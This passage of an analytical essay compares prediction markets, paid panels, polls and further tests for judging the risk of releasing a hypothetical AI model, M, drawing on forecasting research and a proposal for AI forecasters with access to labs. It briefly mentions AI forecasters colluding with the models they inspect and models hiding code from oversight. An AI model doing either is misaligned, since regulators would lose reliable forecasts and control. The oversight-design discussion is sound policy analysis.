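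AI traders would be more valuable if each had different evidence. A sponsor could give one of them M's test logs, give another access to M itself, and let a third try to break M's safeguards. Using AI traders this way could also make testing cheaper. The b needed to pay for a test is proportional to the test's cost. If an AI evaluator could run the $50,000 test for $5,000, b could fall from $690,000 to about $69,000, and the sponsor's worst-case loss would fall from $1.6 million to about $160,000.

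### Forecasters with access to the labs

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or an outside body run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would separately estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months if a lab carried on as planned. If the estimates rose above a threshold, regulators would pause that lab's development of new models. The lab could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had stayed low for a set period.

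Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as an exchange contract. In his example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to the public by June 2028 without stronger protections against biological misuse. They would estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause. He leaves most thresholds for later work, but says that a more than 10% risk of human extinction within a year would require immediate action.

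He relies on AI forecasters more than markets because a market needs enough trading on every contract, while AI systems can cover many events and update their estimates as soon as the evidence changes. Public traders also don't have access to the labs' internal information. Markets would still have a supporting role. The AI forecasters would take public prices into account, and labs could run internal markets in which employees had to trade with money the lab gave them.

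The agency pays for its AI forecasts whatever it decides, so the proposal also avoids the problem in decision markets that a warning can earn a trader nothing. Alexander adds that people can ask an AI what effect a decision would have, even though no contract can settle that question. However, nobody can grade the answer afterwards. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of each regulation's effects would be more useful for choosing between regulations, but he expects the answers to depend heavily on the details of each one.

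Before regulators relied on the systems, Abaluck would test them on more frequent events, such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and minor security incidents. He would also compare them with markets and expert human forecasters. These tests could show whether inside access improves forecasts. They couldn't show whether a forecast of a 2% chance of a million deaths is accurate, but a market's forecast would be just as hard to check.

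Shared errors could be a serious problem for the agency because it would have only a few AI systems, probably built on models from the labs it was inspecting. Abaluck also worries that the systems could collude with the models they judge. He would use systems from several sources and not tell the labs which ones. To protect trade secrets, he would run them without outside network access, so that a system built on Anthropic's Claude couldn't send OpenAI's code to Anthropic. The systems would release only probabilities, and their explanations would be sealed for regulators.

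A lab or its models could still hide evidence. Abaluck proposes fines, suspensions and criminal penalties for labs that do this, but doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code. A private market could help, because an employee might know something the AI forecasters hadn't seen. If the agency opened the market at the forecasters' estimate and that employee pushed the price up, the agency would know where to investigate next.

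## What the same money buys from paid forecasters

A sponsor that already knows its ten evaluators could pay them to state their probabilities and combine the answers itself, instead of having them trade. It could also spend the money on another test. In the laboratory, groups of three students did at least as well with an iterated poll as with Hanson's market maker. Larger trials, with hundreds of forecasters, have compared markets and polls on questions about real events that took months to settle.

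### Markets and polls in the Good Judgment Project

The biggest trial came from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team in an IARPA forecasting tournament. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls to forecast 261 geopolitical events. People in the markets traded through order books, and the project ranked them by earnings. People in the polls entered probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the trial ran for two ten-month seasons with teams of up to 15. It excluded the "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers, whom the project moved into a separate group after each season.

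In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and then recalibrated the result. Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20% in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports a related experiment that shows how much each adjustment helped. It covered 113 yes-or-no questions and 535 people whom the project had assigned to a market. Traders had to state a probability with every order, so the same people supplied both market prices and stated probabilities. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and the table halves them to give the usual squared error.

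| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Stated probabilities, simple average | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent fifth of them | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by track record | 0.109 |
| Also pushed toward 0% or 100% | 0.105 |
| Average of the market price and the fully adjusted poll | 0.105 |

The adjusted poll's lead over the market could easily be chance. The combined forecast's lead is more convincing, because the forecast beat the market price on 85% of the questions. The traders' stated beliefs therefore contained information that the price didn't reflect. But the traders could see the price when they stated those beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that a sponsor could do without the market.

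The polls beat the market only early on. In the first half of each question's life, the adjusted poll scored 0.116 and the market 0.136, where lower is better. In the second half they were about equal, at 0.096 and 0.093. The early scores are more relevant to a sponsor deciding whether to release M, because it needs its answer before the 180 days begin. However, market prices were also less accurate when the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide. An LMSR has no such gap, so its prices might have come closer to the poll's early accuracy.

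In *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi ran a real-money LMSR market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and 2024. About 300 people took part in each of three rounds. They suggest that a well-run market may be more accurate than a poll, though they call their comparison "far from conclusive". They also think the Good Judgment Project put more effort into motivating its teams than into motivating its traders, who had no money at stake.

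Real money doesn't guarantee that a market will be more accurate than paid forecasters, though. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports that the company's paid superforecasters scored 0.135 on central banks' interest-rate decisions and Polymarket scored 0.159 (lower is better). The company was testing its own product, and its sample of 1,756 daily forecasts covers far fewer decisions, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests.

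Who does the forecasting seems to matter at least as much as the method. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, as saying markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, while teams of superforecasters beat markets by 15% to 30%.

### Adjusting the answers of ten people

A sponsor with ten evaluators would struggle to copy the adjustments that made the polls so accurate. Atanasov says the project could use a forecaster's record only after about twenty questions. Twenty contracts like the one on M would produce about two incidents, too few to show who judges incidents well. The sponsor could instead score its evaluators on how well they predict safety test results, which arrive quickly. Asking them to rate their own expertise wouldn't work as well, because people in the project who called themselves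 experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate.

Without track records, the best comparison in Dana and colleagues' experiment is the average of recent forecasts, which scored worse than the market.

The final adjustment could be dangerous here. If p is the average forecast, the project replaced it with

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This formula turns 70% into 84%, which is reasonable because averaging tends to leave forecasts too close to the middle. But it also turns 20% into 6%. If the sponsor started at 10% and all ten evaluators said 20%, the result would be lower than the sponsor's starting estimate, even though every evaluator thought the risk was higher. For a rare event, the sponsor should push the average away from its own starting estimate instead of away from 50%. In this example, that would turn 20% into 36%, the same result as for the two evaluators with independent evidence.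 This adjustment would be a mistake if all ten had read the same test logs.

### Predicting which experiments will replicate

Researchers have also compared markets and surveys on whether published experiments will give the same result when repeated. This task is closer to judging M, because specialists have to assess technical evidence. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Participating researchers answered a survey, then traded in an LMSR market. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added a newer set.

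| | Gordon and colleagues, 103 findings | Chandrashekar and colleagues, 28 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes the market got right | 73% | 64% |
| Outcomes the survey got right | 66% | 64% |
| Market's average distance from the outcome | 0.384 | 0.40 |
| Survey's average distance from the outcome | 0.423 | 0.46 |

The markets had smaller errors in both sets, mainly because their prices were further from 50% than the survey averages. In the larger set, the difference in the number of correct outcomes could be due to chance, but the difference in average error almost certainly wasn't. Most of the difference in average error disappeared when Gordon and colleagues used the share of people who thought a finding more likely than not to replicate, instead of averaging their probabilities, which lowered the survey's error to 0.39.

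A rule that needed no forecasters did nearly as well as the markets. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or lower, which chance alone would rarely produce, replicated 74% of the time, while the rest replicated 28% of the time. Those rates imply that predicting replication for only the first group would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Using each group's rate as the forecast for its findings would give a Brier score of about 0.198, while Gordon (2019) reports 0.192 for the markets. The rule has a slight advantage because its rates come from the data it is tested on. Even so, a sponsor should check what it can predict from M's published test scores before paying for forecasts.

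Other fields show the same pattern. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, compared markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting and movie events. For American football, betting markets had only a tiny advantage over polls.

Low prices were more reliable than high ones in the replication markets. Only three of the 31 findings that closed below 50 cents replicated, whereas about a third of the others failed to replicate. Traders were too optimistic overall, expecting 63% of findings to replicate when about half did. Some of the failures may have come from replications too small to detect a real effect, but evaluators could be similarly optimistic about safety.

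Prices also improved quickly, with 65% of the eventual improvement coming in the first hour and about 90% within 69 trades. Ten evaluators would each have to make about seven trades to reach 69, and they might still learn less because there are fewer of them.

Chandrashekar and colleagues gave each trader $50 to trade with. With 64 traders in one round and 50 in the other, that comes to at most $5,700, or about $200 per finding. The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, barely better than giving every finding the same 57% chance. The team doubts that the markets' small advantage is worth their extra cost, and adds that repeating an experiment is much more informative than forecasting its result. A sponsor deciding between a market on M and another test of M faces much the same choice.

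### Which experts to ask about AI

If a panel is to judge M, the sponsor must choose between people who know the technology and people who forecast well. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviews the evidence on this choice and finds surprisingly little. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers suspect, with only 40% confidence, that expertise matters more in machine learning.

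They also describe a comparison in which a market of ordinary forecasters did about as well as a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. That result may not apply to a sponsor who wants to pay for private evidence about M. The analysts may have been trading outside their specialties, and a secret report on one country doesn't help anyone predict events in another. An evaluator who has tested M, by contrast, would be forecasting what they tested.

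Panels on AI itself are harder to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute paid economists to join AI experts and superforecasters in a survey about AI's economic effects. The AI experts tended to expect faster growth than the economists, and it will take years to find out who was right. As *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* points out, the economists had almost nothing at stake if they were wrong. A panel on dangerous capabilities would be just as hard to grade unless the sponsor also asked about tests with early results.

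Panel members can, however, explain their forecasts. In the earlier cyberattack example, an incident happens only if M can plan the attack and its safeguards fail. Suppose one evaluator is certain that M can plan the attack but gives the safeguards a 10% chance of failing. Another is certain that the safeguards will fail but gives M a 10% chance of being able to plan the attack. Both put the overall chance of an incident at 10%, so neither would move a market price of 10 cents. An iterated poll that asked about each step and collected reasons would show them that they disagreed about both steps. If each was right about the step they were certain of, an incident would be almost inevitable once someone tried the attack.

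### Why a market can be a costly way to learn

Critics of prediction markets argue that a sponsor who knows where to find the evidence should buy it directly. Suppose a contract pays on one flip of a coin, every possible bias is equally likely, and anyone can flip the coin beforehand for $1. Later flips barely change the estimate, so the reward for trading on one more is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number already made. With b at $10,000, traders would stop after about 70 flips. The sponsor would pay them about $1,860 on average, enough to buy about 1,860 flips directly. To double the number of flips traders make, the sponsor would have to quadruple b.

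The waste is smaller with a few expensive tests, and on average there is none if the sponsor wants only one $50,000 test of M. But if the sponsor wants several tests with independent errors, b must be large enough to make the last test worth running, which makes the earlier ones too profitable. Three tests would cost about $198,000 through the market instead of $150,000, and five about $455,000 instead of $250,000. For five tests, the sponsor would also need $4.4 million in reserve.

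The sponsor could recover some of the waste by auctioning to one forecaster the right to be paid under a scoring rule. In the coin example, a forecaster who expected to earn $1,860 after spending $70 on flips would bid up to about $1,790, and competition between bidders would return most of that money to the sponsor. If the winner thought a market would improve the forecast, it could open one itself. But the sponsor would depend on a single forecaster, who might have to risk $900,000 for a test of M.

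The usual reply is that a market is worth the extra cost when the sponsor doesn't know who the experts are or can't trust them. An open market also rewards people who have found a flaw in M but whom the sponsor would not have thought to invite to a panel. This advantage mostly disappears if the sponsor has to choose the traders for confidentiality reasons.

Resistance to bias is a better reason to prefer a market. In the blog post *Superforecasting* (2017), a trader from the Good Judgment Project's markets notes that nobody has tested the project's teams under political pressure. If a team's forecast had helped decide whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, partisans might have tried to join, and its members might have come under the same pressure as the CIA. In a market, anyone who wants to keep a price wrong has to keep losing money to the traders who correct it.

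That protection depends on how much traders can earn by correcting the price. If a high price would block M's release and cancel the contract, nobody earns anything by correcting a falsely reassuring price, and the protection fails. A market also has to persuade people who distrust the panel, but laboratory participants trusted discussion groups more than markets.

### One budget, five ways to spend it

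The table compares ways of spending up to about $50,000 on the decision about M. An asterisk marks a figure that is assumed or depends on an assumed cost, amount of time or kind of evidence. The tournament has the same prize pool as Metaculus's contest on AI and jobs, with $30,000 for accuracy and $5,000 for useful comments. Metaculus also pays professional forecasters to take part in that contest, which a Metaculus employee describes in a comment on the article about AI-impact markets.

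| | Average payment | Money that must stand ready | Participants' time | What the sponsor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSR, b of $10,000 | $805* | $23,030 | 100 hours* | One probability based on evidence that evaluators already have |
| LMSR, b of $690,000 | $50,000* | $1.6 million* | 340 hours* | One probability that probably reflects a new test |
| Prize tournament | $35,000 | $35,000 | 500 hours* | Probabilities on many questions, with some reasons, mostly from public evidence |
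| Paid panel | $50,000* | $50,000* | 250 hours* | Ten probabilities, the reasons for them and where evaluators disagree |
| Contract for one more test | $50,000* | $50,000* | 250 hours* | The full test result, which implies a risk of 31%* or 2.7%* |

These figures assume that:

- ten evaluators spend 10 hours each on the small market;
- one evaluator spends 250 hours on a test in the large market, while the other nine spend 10 hours each;
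- 100 people spend 5 hours each on the tournament;
- the panel's ten members spend 25 hours each;
- an hour of a panel member's or tester's time costs $200.

The $805 applies if existing evidence would move the price to 30 cents or 2 cents and if trading stops when the sponsor makes its decision. The table leaves out staff time, which could add $13,000 or more to the cost of running a market.

The small market looks cheap mainly because it doesn't pay for the evaluators' time. If they split $805 for 100 hours of work, they would earn about $8 an hour, so most would probably make one quick trade or none. This market makes sense only when the evaluators already have their evidence and can trade in a few minutes.

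The large market costs the same on average as ordering a test, but the sponsor needs over 30 times as much money in reserve and may never see the test report. In return, the sponsor doesn't have to choose the test, which could be worth a lot if the evaluators know much better than the sponsor where M is likely to fail. The sponsor could get much of the same benefit by paying each evaluator for five hours to recommend a test and interpret the result, which would add $10,000 to the cost of the test.

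The tournament is poorly suited to confidential evidence, but it is a cheap way to get a starting estimate. The Good Judgment Project gave a $250 gift card to each trader who forecast at least 25 events. Even if all 535 people in Dana and colleagues' experiment had earned one, the gift cards would have cost less than $1,200 per question.

A sponsor that runs a market can also poll its traders for almost nothing by asking for a probability with every trade. In Dana and colleagues' simulations, using those answers only for the first 30 days of each question improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.109, about half the gain from using them throughout.
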